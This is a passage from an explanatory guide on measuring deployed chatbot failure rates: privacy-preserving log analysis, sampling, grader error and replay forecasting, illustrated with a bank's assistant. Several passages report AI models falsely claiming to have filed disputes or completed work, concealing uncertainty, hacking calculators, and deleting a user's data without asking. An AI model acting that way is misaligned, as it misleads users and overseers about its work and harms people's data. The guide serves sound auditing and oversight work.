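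Liu and colleagues ran Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many topics it covered out of those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total ε in the table is the sum of the parts they report, including 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the list of words.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered | Judges preferring Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 90.7% | not given |
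| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 as privacy tightened, mainly because the private form of k-means found fewer usable groups. Even the "high privacy" setting has an ε of 5. Language-model judges preferred Urania's summaries at every setting, but comparing two summaries of one conversation can't reveal that most topics are missing. Both kinds of summary also scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when judged separately.

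Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so a customer who comes back ten times has weaker protection. But even weak guarantees helped against the attack by Annamalai and colleagues. The attacker's confident answers were always right on Clio, while 15% to 51% were right on Urania with an ε of 25, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary. With an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

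Google has since used Urania on real conversations to study what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana, to do (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). Urania suits the study of viral trends because they are by definition common.

SHIP, a newer Google system, starts from the analyst's questions and identifies the attributes they involve, such as the subject of a conversation and the type of fault. It then produces an artificial table with roughly the same combinations of attributes as the real conversations. An auditor could use the table to see whether false claims are more common in conversations about cards or about loans. On WildChat, Chen and colleagues found that SHIP's answers to factual questions were, on average, 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the strongest alternative. SHIP also has a model suggest categories from general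 knowledge, so the list can include a rare fault that would have been missed using the data alone. The count for such a fault is still noisy, and an auditor can't use a row to rerun a conversation because the table contains only attributes.

### Synthetic conversations modelled on real ones

The bank could train a language model on its log and give the auditor conversations that the model generates to replay. The auditor could read them, sort them and send them to any scanner. With ordinary training, the model might memorize an account number and repeat it. Differentially private training reduces this risk by limiting how much any one conversation can change the model and adding noise to each update.

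*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends this kind of training for the best synthetic text, provided there is enough private data and computing power. A bank with a few hundred pilot customers probably doesn't have enough data. It could instead leave the model as it is, show it real conversations while it writes, and add noise to its choice of words. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this usually weakens the privacy guarantee with every token, or piece of a word, which limits how much text the model can produce. Newer methods try to avoid this limit. In *InvisibleInk* (2025), the guarantee depends on the length of the generated texts but not on their number. Its tests used documents such as hospital discharge summaries and Yelp reviews, which are much more uniform than chats with a bank.

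Differential privacy limits how much any one person's conversation can change what the generator writes, so the generator will miss problems that appear in only one conversation. Suppose one customer pastes in a statement with a strange layout that confuses the assistant. If a generator trained without her conversation would write something similar once in a million tries, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a generator trained with it would do so at most about 2.7 times in a million. The auditor will almost certainly never see that message. Differential privacy is meant to have this effect, because messages that only one person would write are the most likely to identify their author.

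If 24 customers had pasted in such statements, the guarantee would no longer prevent the generator from learning the pattern, but the noise still might. Annamalai and colleagues note that differential privacy often reduces quality most for outliers and underrepresented groups. Synthetic conversations can also be unrealistic in the same ways as generated questions. The bank can check for some of this by comparing totals from the real and synthetic sets. If 4.9% of real messages contain pasted documents but only 2% of synthetic ones do, the auditor has reason to distrust any failure rate from the synthetic set and to test pasted documents separately.

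### How to check a company's totals

Suppose the bank reports 24 failures in 100,000 conversations. It might have used a lenient grader, left out the worst week or made up the number. It could even report zero and blame the noise, if the noise is large enough.

Rereading a random sample of conversations can show that a grader misses common faults, but it is unlikely to reveal that it misses rare ones. If an auditor reads 300 conversations that the grader passed and finds no failures, the failure rate among all the conversations it passed could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 in 100,000. Planting known cases is more useful. The auditor could write 200 realistic conversations, 50 of them with the fault, and have the bank's system grade them along with the real ones. If the system finds 45 of the 50, the auditor knows roughly what share of real cases it misses. The bank must not be able to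 tell which conversations the auditor wrote.

Other records can also serve as a check. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic had a model label what each session was for, then compared the labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code. The bank could similarly compare the disputes its assistant claimed to have filed with those in its dispute system. The bank owns both records, but it would have to falsify them consistently to hide a problem.

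Secure enclaves can prove which program produced a total. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose loading the model, the auditor's code and the test data into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Their prototype ran standard tests on Llama 3.1. If the enclave also generates the noise, the company can't keep redrawing it until it gets a value that makes the result look good.

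Google has gone further with data from people's own devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each device encrypts its data and specifies what the server may do with it. A language model analyzes the data inside an enclave, and only differentially private totals leave it. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, the privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributes, and outsiders can check the published code. Google has used the system to study how people use its Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives a feature's real-world error rate as an example of what such totals can measure.

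None of this proves that the log was complete. An enclave can sign an accurate count of a log from which someone has already deleted the worst conversations. The auditor should choose the dates and compare the number of conversations with an independent figure, such as the model provider's bill. The bank should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the log before learning what the test will look for, so that later deletions can be detected.

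### Which arrangement suits which auditor

The bank's own testers should work inside a secured environment, because they already have lawful access to the log and can look into any failure they find. A few named people should read conversations that a grader has picked out, plus a small random sample. The team should add noise to counts before publishing them, but doesn't need to for counts it keeps internal.

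An outside firm that the bank hires should ask for totals on every fault it can name in advance, and plant known cases to check those totals. To look for unknown faults, it should send one or two people to read the log at the bank's offices rather than take a copy.

A regulator needs more than the company's word. It should choose the period and the grader itself, require an enclave or its own staff on site, and keep the right to read the conversations behind a surprising total.

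Academic researchers studying a large provider will usually get group summaries at best. They should use these to learn what people do with the system, and ask for fixed categories when they want a rate. They should never treat a fault's absence from the summaries as evidence that it doesn't occur.

Scanner developers need text they can share, so they should build and debug their tests on synthetic conversations generated with differential privacy. They should then ask a company that holds real conversations to run the finished tests and return the totals.

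## Draw the sample and estimate the failure rate

Once the bank and its auditor agree on access to the log, they have to decide which messages to test. A few hundred messages will probably contain no failures, but grading a whole month's traffic may cost more than the bank wants to spend.

### Messages, conversations and customers

A failure rate can be measured per message, per conversation or per customer. OpenAI's replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* counted replies to randomly chosen user messages, so a conversation with 20 user messages was 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one.

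An auditor can count most faults reply by reply, but some appear only across several replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help instead of taking the obvious next step. A grader that saw only one of those replies would probably pass it. To measure a fault like this, the auditor should grade whole conversations.

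Counting customers shows how many people a fault affects, which a low failure rate per message can hide. At the bank's rate in the earlier example, 24.3 failures per 100,000 messages, a customer who sends 50 messages a year has about a 1.2% chance of receiving at least one bad reply that year, assuming failures are independent.

Bad replies within a conversation often aren't independent. If 24 bad replies come from four conversations with six each, drawing one more or one fewer such conversation would change the count by a quarter. The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing conversations at random, testing one random message from each, and weighting each result by the number of messages in its conversation. Without the weights, long conversations would count for too little.

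### The time window

OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's actual failure rates from 7 to 21 days after its release. Skipping the first week makes sense because many people may have been trying out the new model rather than using it normally.

The bank should draw messages from several whole weeks, including at least one payday and one date on which it sends out statements. A larger sample from a single week is no substitute, because if the failure rate is 18 per 100,000 that week and 31 the next, even a perfect measurement of the first week would predict the second poorly. This is a real concern because OpenAI found that typical faults varied from week to week, although the faults that varied most changed more between models than between weeks.

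### How many messages to test

As before, *n* independent draws miss a fault of rate θ with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{3}{\theta}$$

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. About 3/θ draws therefore give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At the bank's overall rate, that is about 12,300 messages.

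By the same rule, if all *n* messages pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 500 messages, the limit is 600 per 100,000, about 25 times the bank's actual rate.

Estimating the failure rate takes many more messages than finding one failure. When failures are rare, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample with about 96 failures.

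| Failure rate | Messages for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Messages to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per 100,000 | 300 | 9,500 |
| 24.3 per 100,000 | 12,300 | 395,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

### OpenAI's detection limit

To set their preregistered limit for new kinds of fault, OpenAI's researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurs at least 10 times. They also allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them.

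Dividing the 5% equally among 10 kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The total chance of a miss then can't exceed 5%, even if the faults tend to occur together. The detection limit θ* is the lowest rate at which

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta^*) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

where *N* is the number of conversations. A fault that should occur 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. With 700,000 conversations, the limit is therefore 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

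Most of this limit comes from requiring 10 occurrences. If one occurrence of one kind of fault were enough, the limit would be only 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring 10 occurrences raises it to 2.2, and allowing for 10 kinds of fault raises it to 2.9. If detecting a fault took 50 occurrences, the limit would be about 10 per 100,000.

The same rule would be far too demanding for the bank with a sample of 12,300 messages. The limit would be about 163 per 100,000, nearly seven times the combined rate of all the bank's known failures.

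### Stratified sampling

The bank can look for a particular fault with far fewer messages if it knows which kind of message is likely to trigger it. In the earlier example, failures on pasted documents occur 9.8 times per 100,000 random messages, so the auditor needs about 30,600 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the auditor draws only messages with pasted documents, where the failure rate is 1 in 500, about 1,500 are enough.

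Stratified sampling applies this idea to the whole log. The auditor divides the messages into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each. The estimate of the overall rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_k W_k \frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

where *W*ₖ is the share of all messages that belong to group *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of them tested, and *x*ₖ is the number of failures. Suppose the auditor tests 36,000 messages and finds exactly the expected number of failures in each group.

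| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Messages tested | Failures found | Contribution per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 30,000 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Messages with pasted documents | 4.9% | 5,000 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Direct attacks | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0 |
| All messages | 100% | 36,000 | 63 | 24.3 |

Without weights, 63 failures in 36,000 messages would give an estimated failure rate of 175 per 100,000. The weights correct this to the true rate of 24.3. Each failure on an ordinary question adds about 3.2 per 100,000 to the estimate, and each failure on a direct attack adds 0.1.

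The bank can sort messages into groups imperfectly. It might use a simple rule, such as counting any message above a certain length as a pasted document. If the rule puts some card statements among the ordinary questions, the test becomes less efficient, but the estimate remains unbiased because the bank can count exactly how many messages the rule put in each group. Estimating each group's share from a small pilot is riskier. If the share of pasted documents could be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.2%, their contribution to the failure rate could range from 7.2 to 12.4 per 100,000.

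To get the most precise overall estimate, the auditor should divide the sample in proportion to

$$W_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$$

where *f*ₖ is the failure rate in group *k*. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The auditor doesn't know the failure rates beforehand, but rough guesses from a pilot are usually good enough. For the bank, the best division would be about 80% ordinary questions, 18% pasted documents and 2% attacks, which is close to the division in the table.

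Even this division is only as precise as a random sample of about 62,000 messages, so it saves roughly 40% of the work. Looking for the fault in pasted documents saved 95%. The saving is smaller here because ordinary questions cause 39% of all failures, and the auditor has no way to tell which ones will fail.

### Giving each message its own weight

Importance sampling uses a separate probability for each message instead of a few groups. A small model might score every message for risk, so that the auditor can draw the risky ones more often. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of drawing message *x* from ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimate is

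$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, g(x_i)$$

where *g*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the reply fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure on a message that was 20 times as likely to enter the test as it would be in ordinary traffic counts as one twentieth of a failure. The method is unbiased as long as every message that could fail has some chance of selection.

The estimate can be very unstable if the scores are wrong. Suppose the small model scores a message as harmless, making it 50 times less likely to enter the test than under random sampling. If the auditor draws that message in a sample of 10,000 and the assistant fails, that one failure adds 500 per 100,000 to the estimate, about 20 times the true rate. A simple safeguard is to draw half of the sample at random and half by score, so that no weight exceeds 2.

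Experiments with language models suggest that this instability matters in practice. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) showed that a model smaller than the one under test can be used to choose which questions to label. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to models that write free text. Weighting questions individually gave no improvement over random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model was often confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one, and the resulting weights dominated the estimate.

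Grouping the questions worked better. The smaller model answered each question ten times, and the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They then labeled more questions from the groups whose answers varied more. With 70 labeled questions, the squared error of the estimate was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. But the benchmarks were exams with known answers, where mistakes are much more common than failures in the bank's traffic, so the savings may not carry over to that traffic.

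### Earlier methods for neural networks

Researchers had studied the same problem with image classifiers. A hospital may have thousands of scans from its own patients but need a biopsy to find out whether a classifier labeled a scan correctly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, used the law of total variance to reduce the number of labels:

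$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = E[\mathrm{Var}(H \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[H \mid Z])$$

*H* is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *Z* is something the tester can observe without a label. If the sample contains every value of *Z* in the right proportion, the last term no longer adds to the error. This is called conditioning, and stratified sampling is one form of it.

For *Z*, Li and colleagues used the activity in the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before it produces an answer. They needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They also tried grouping images by the classifier's confidence. This worked very well when the classifier suited the images but badly when it didn't, which is when an auditor has most reason to test a system.

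*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for finding many failures and estimating accuracy with the same sample. DeepEST usually favors images that seem likely to cause a mistake, but draws about one in five at random in case those predictions are wrong. It then weights the results by each image's chance of selection. The table compares two versions of DeepEST with random sampling, using 200 tests from sets of 10,000 images. Precision is relative to random sampling, so a figure above 1 means a better estimate of accuracy.

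| Classifier and image set | Failures found at random | Failures found using confidence (precision) | Failures found using confidence and distance from the training data (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, handwritten digits | 1.9 | 44.6 (0.8) | 11.9 (7.9) |
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 2.8 | 65.1 (0.6) | 24.1 (16.8) |
| CN12, objects in 10 classes | 37.9 | 106.1 (0.6) | 70.8 (2.8) |
| VGG16, objects in 10 classes | 12.6 | 85.0 (0.1) | 24.9 (0.5) |
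| VGG16, objects in 100 classes | 57.3 | 131.2 (0.3) | 108.7 (0.7) |

The version that found the most failures gave a worse estimate of accuracy than random sampling in all five cases. The combined version found fewer failures but gave a better estimate in three. An auditor who wants one sample to both find failures and estimate accuracy may therefore have to compromise on each. *DeepSample (2024)* continues this work by comparing eight sampling methods.

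When failures are rare, a small random sample can miss all of them. In one of Guerriero and colleagues' experiments, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so those 18 gave an accuracy estimate of 100% for a classifier whose actual accuracy was 99.05%.

### Using customers' reactions

Unlike a set of images, a chat log includes the user's reaction to each answer. Sheahan describes how OpenAI had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

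The faults varied. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the model, without asking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted whole rows. The user came back annoyed that all their data was gone. Without that reaction, a grader might not have recognized the fault.

However, a doubled failure rate helps only modestly. Suppose moods worsen in 10% of the bank's conversations, and failures are twice as common there as elsewhere. An auditor who reads only those conversations will miss 82% of the failures. Customers won't react to a fault they haven't noticed, such as the assistant falsely claiming to have filed a dispute. They may also be annoyed when the assistant correctly refuses to give investment advice. Conversations with worsening moods would make a useful group in a stratified sample, but the auditor should still draw from the other conversations.

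### Estimating the probability of very rare failures

These methods still require the auditor to see some failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling for such cases and cite several methods for estimating rare events.

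#### Making failures more likely

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used importance sampling to estimate how likely transformers with one to four layers were to produce a particular token, given a random string of a certain type, such as English words or pieces of Python code. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which the researchers measured by running each model about 4 billion times. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. But it needed access to the models' internal calculations, and the inputs were nothing like conversations.

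*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) studies rare replies to a fixed message instead of rare messages. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they generated 10,000 replies from it to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. A test that generates only one reply per request can miss most of these requests.

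Generating 10,000 replies to every message takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe one. This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For instance, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

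Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An estimate for one message is therefore a poor guide to the many other ways customers might ask the same thing. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of questions and left estimates for everyday messages to future work. Their method also requires the model's weights, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

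#### Extrapolating from the riskiest messages

The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts with the probability *p*ᵢ that each test message produces a bad reply. The chance of at least one bad reply to *n* messages is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Most of the risk often comes from the few messages with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolated from those. They converted each probability to the score −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest messages, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of messages. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of messages.

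When the researchers used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could be the difference between one leaked customer record a month and ten. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this took little compute. They also assumed that the test messages came from the same distribution as the messages in use, which would hold for the bank only if its sample were representative.

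#### Learning which details cause failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in simple math problems and found that failures were heavily concentrated in certain values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A program learned which values caused mistakes, tested them more often and weighted the results to correct for this. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for equally precise results.

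The bank could try this for rules with clear answers, such as the 60-day limit on disputes. It could write a template, fill it in with different purchase dates, amounts and card types, then weight the results by how often each combination occurs in real disputes. The method would be harder to apply to open-ended questions about savings, which can't be captured by changing a few values.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a program that estimates the probability of a rare behavior in stages, without the model's weights or a template. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and half of those produce one over the limit, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. After each stage, the program generates new prompts similar to those that passed. It needed as few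 as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long replies.

These probabilities apply to artificial prompts that RareTrap assembles from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use. The method also needs a fault that varies by degree, such as an overlong reply. A leaked balance has no lesser degrees to measure, because the assistant either reveals it or doesn't.

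### When most flags are false alarms

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. Suppose the bank's grader detects 90% of real failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. In 100,000 messages with 24.3 failures, it will flag about 22 real failures and 100 good replies. Only about 18% of the flagged replies are real failures, and the apparent failure rate is 122 per 100,000, five times the true rate.

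If the auditor knows the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *a*, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\text{share of replies flagged} - a}{r - a}$$

This correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumes 0.1% but the real rate is 0.12%, the corrected failure rate comes out at about 47 per 100,000 instead of 24.3. Measuring the false-alarm rate even to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require checking about 100,000 good replies.

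Having people read the flagged replies is much easier. They would find about 22 real failures among the 122 flags, and dividing that number by the grader's recall of 90% gives the true rate. If there are too many flags to read, they can read a random sample. The auditor can estimate recall from planted failures, but 50 may be too few. If the grader finds 45 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. This uncertainty alone would put the failure rate between about 23 and 28 per 100,000.

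Stratified sampling helps here too, because false alarms make up a smaller share of flags where failures are common. If the grader is equally accurate in every group, 98% of its flags on direct attacks are real failures, compared with 64% on pasted documents and 8% on ordinary questions. Human readers should concentrate on the ordinary questions, where a flag is most likely to be false and a false alarm has the largest weight.

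Some companies use a cheap grader for everything and check it against a better one. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere (2026)* describes one such system, calibrated by a language model. In about 300 audits, the cheap system's 95% confidence interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time. But this measures only agreement with the language model, so any mistakes the two share would go unnoticed.

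### Detectors that had never seen a chat

An error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Researchers labeled 7.1% of the messages as toxic, a category that included jailbreaks. They then tested existing detectors, many of which came from work on social media posts.

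| Detector | Share of toxic messages found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |

An auditor who only counted flags would have been badly wrong with any of these detectors. OpenAI's tool flagged about one seventh as many messages as were toxic, and HateBERT flagged about 12 times as many. Perspective API's high share of correct flags could be especially misleading, because someone who checked only its flags would conclude that it worked well.

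Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model twice, once on six older datasets combined and once on their own set of real chats. The version trained on the older data found 37% of toxic messages and 5% of jailbreaks, and the version trained on chats found 69% and 84%. People on social media usually state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a harmful request can look polite.

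Many graders are now general-purpose reasoning models that follow written criteria, so they don't need thousands of labeled examples of each fault. They can also judge the model's reply in context, while the ToxicChat detectors judged only the user's message. In Sheahan's comparison of three OpenAI models as graders, GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1. The stronger graders found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms, and their severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

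That comparison used a test set in which bad behavior was more common than in production. A grader's flags are more often correct on such a set than on ordinary traffic, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The bank should therefore check any grader on its own customers' messages.

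## Replay the sample and check that it resembles real use

Suppose the bank's provider offers a new model for the assistant. Before switching, the bank wants to know whether customers will get more bad replies. It has a sample of customers' messages and a grader it has checked, so it can find out by replaying the sample, provided the replay is close enough to real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure in five steps. At the bank, they would look like this:

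1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it, starting with the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply under the conditions it will meet in use, with the same system prompt, customer record, tools and settings.
3. Search the replies for kinds of fault that are not yet on the bank's list.
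4. Settle the grader's instructions for every fault on the list, then grade the replies. The share of replies that show a fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the switch, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecast.

If the bank improves its grader between the last two steps, it can't tell a change in the assistant from a change in the grader. It should therefore keep the replayed replies so it can regrade them with the new instructions.

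The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a customer asked in March about a charge from February, and the bank replays the conversation in June with June's date in the system prompt. By that date, the 60-day limit on disputes has passed, so the right answer has changed.

### What a single reply leaves out

The replay stops after one reply, but a real customer would have answered it. If the new model asks vaguer questions than the old one, customers may give it less information, and the resulting mistake may come three replies later. OpenAI's researchers report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they call these experiments preliminary and give no figures. Their graders also judged only the last reply in each conversation, which would make a fault that builds up gradually hard to see, however many turns they simulated.

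Such faults need a separate test. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes long conversations in which a simulated user talks about mental health, emotional dependence or self-harm and reacts to the model's replies. A grader checks every reply. The mental health score rose from 82.0% with GPT-5.5 to 99.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, consistent with the improvement predicted from replay. The self-harm score had fallen from 97.7% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, at 85.6%. OpenAI built these conversations to be difficult, so the scores are not rates that users would experience.

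The new model also has to continue from replies the old model wrote. If the old model wrongly promised to refund a fee, the new one starts from a promise it might never have made, and it could repeat the mistake and look worse than it is. If the old model was cautious, the new one could copy that caution and look better than it is.

A model might notice that the earlier replies are not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, inserted a false earlier reply choosing the other option, and asked for a final decision. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, still identified the inserted reply as its own. Inserted text can therefore affect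 a model's behavior without the model reporting anything odd.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to replay, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's replies in an ordinary conversation with a reply from another source, then asked 14 models whether somebody had tampered with the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, hardly any mentioned the change.

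Some of the clues were superficial. In one set of conversations, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to the assistant's messages, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages. The bank can prevent at least this problem by putting old replies into the exact format the new system uses.

It can also check whether the old model's words affect the forecast by comparing first messages with later ones. A replay of first messages contains none of those words, because the assistant hasn't written anything yet. If the forecast is accurate for first messages but not for later ones, the old model's words are a likely cause of the error, though customers may also have changed how they respond.

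### Dividing the forecast error

When a forecast is wrong, the bank needs to know whether to blame the old conversations or the test environment. Let *r*(new → old) be the failure rate when the new model answers the old model's conversations in a replay, *r*(new → new) the rate when it answers conversations from its own release in the same replay, and *r*(new) its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})} = \frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})} \times \frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}$$

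The left side is the error of the forecast. The first ratio on the right is the effect of using old conversations, because the model and the environment stay the same. The second ratio is the effect of the environment, because the only difference is between the replay and the real system.

Suppose the new assistant fails 24 times per 100,000 replies in real use. A replay of its own traffic gives 12, and a replay of the old traffic gives 18. The replay environment halves the rate, and the old conversations raise it by half. The forecast of 18 is fairly close only because the two errors partly cancel out. If the bank collected newer conversations but left the environment alone, its forecast would get worse, falling toward 12.

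OpenAI's researchers divided the errors for GPT-5.4 in this way and found that the environment was responsible for most of the largest ones. They had forecast calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in that forecast. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

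OpenAI considers this good news because it expects improving the environment to be easier than improving the match between old and new conversations. But nobody can calculate this division before release, because it requires the new model's real traffic.

#### A check that works before release

The bank can test the environment beforehand by having its current model answer that model's own traffic. The failure rate should match the real one. OpenAI's published figures apparently include this comparison. In replays of its own traffic, GPT-5.1 showed harassment in 34.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 70.4 in real use. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 37.6 and 56.0. Replay had clearly underestimated harassment for both models, so a forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 should have looked too low, and the actual rate was 63.4.

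If the environment affects both models in the same way, the bank can correct for it:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = r(\text{old}) \times \frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{old}\to\text{old})}$$

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the actual rate. Across GPT-5.4's nine kinds of disallowed content with difficult prompts, the correction would have reduced the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold. But it would have made four of the nine forecasts worse, so it is worth reporting alongside the plain forecast, not instead of it.

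In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares a replay using GPT-5.6 Sol with one using GPT-5.5 for much the same reason. OpenAI predicted that the new model would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than the old one and falsely claim to have completed work about 30% less often.

Some mismatch between the replayed and real rates is inevitable with small counts. If the replay contains *a* failures and an equally large sample of real traffic contains *b*, chance alone would keep the ratio between them within a factor of about

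$$\exp\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}\right)$$

If replay and real use have the same true failure rate, chance will keep the gap between their measured rates below a certain size 90% of the time. That size is 1.6-fold with 24 failures in each sample, and the bank should not worry about a smaller gap. With 243 failures in each, the bank should look into any gap above about 1.16-fold. In a similar comparison OpenAI made for GPT-5.5, chance could explain some of the gaps between replay and real use, but several were too large.

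### Drift while the model stays the same

Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, typical faults varied more under a single model than between successive models, and either users' habits or updates to the system prompt could be the reason. The bank can separate the two by replaying the same conversations with the old and new system prompts. Because the messages and the model don't change, any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt.

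The GPT-5.4 forecasts were based on seven weeks of GPT-5.2 traffic that included the winter holidays, so the average over those weeks might not describe any particular week well. To forecast the next few weeks, the bank should favor its newest traffic.

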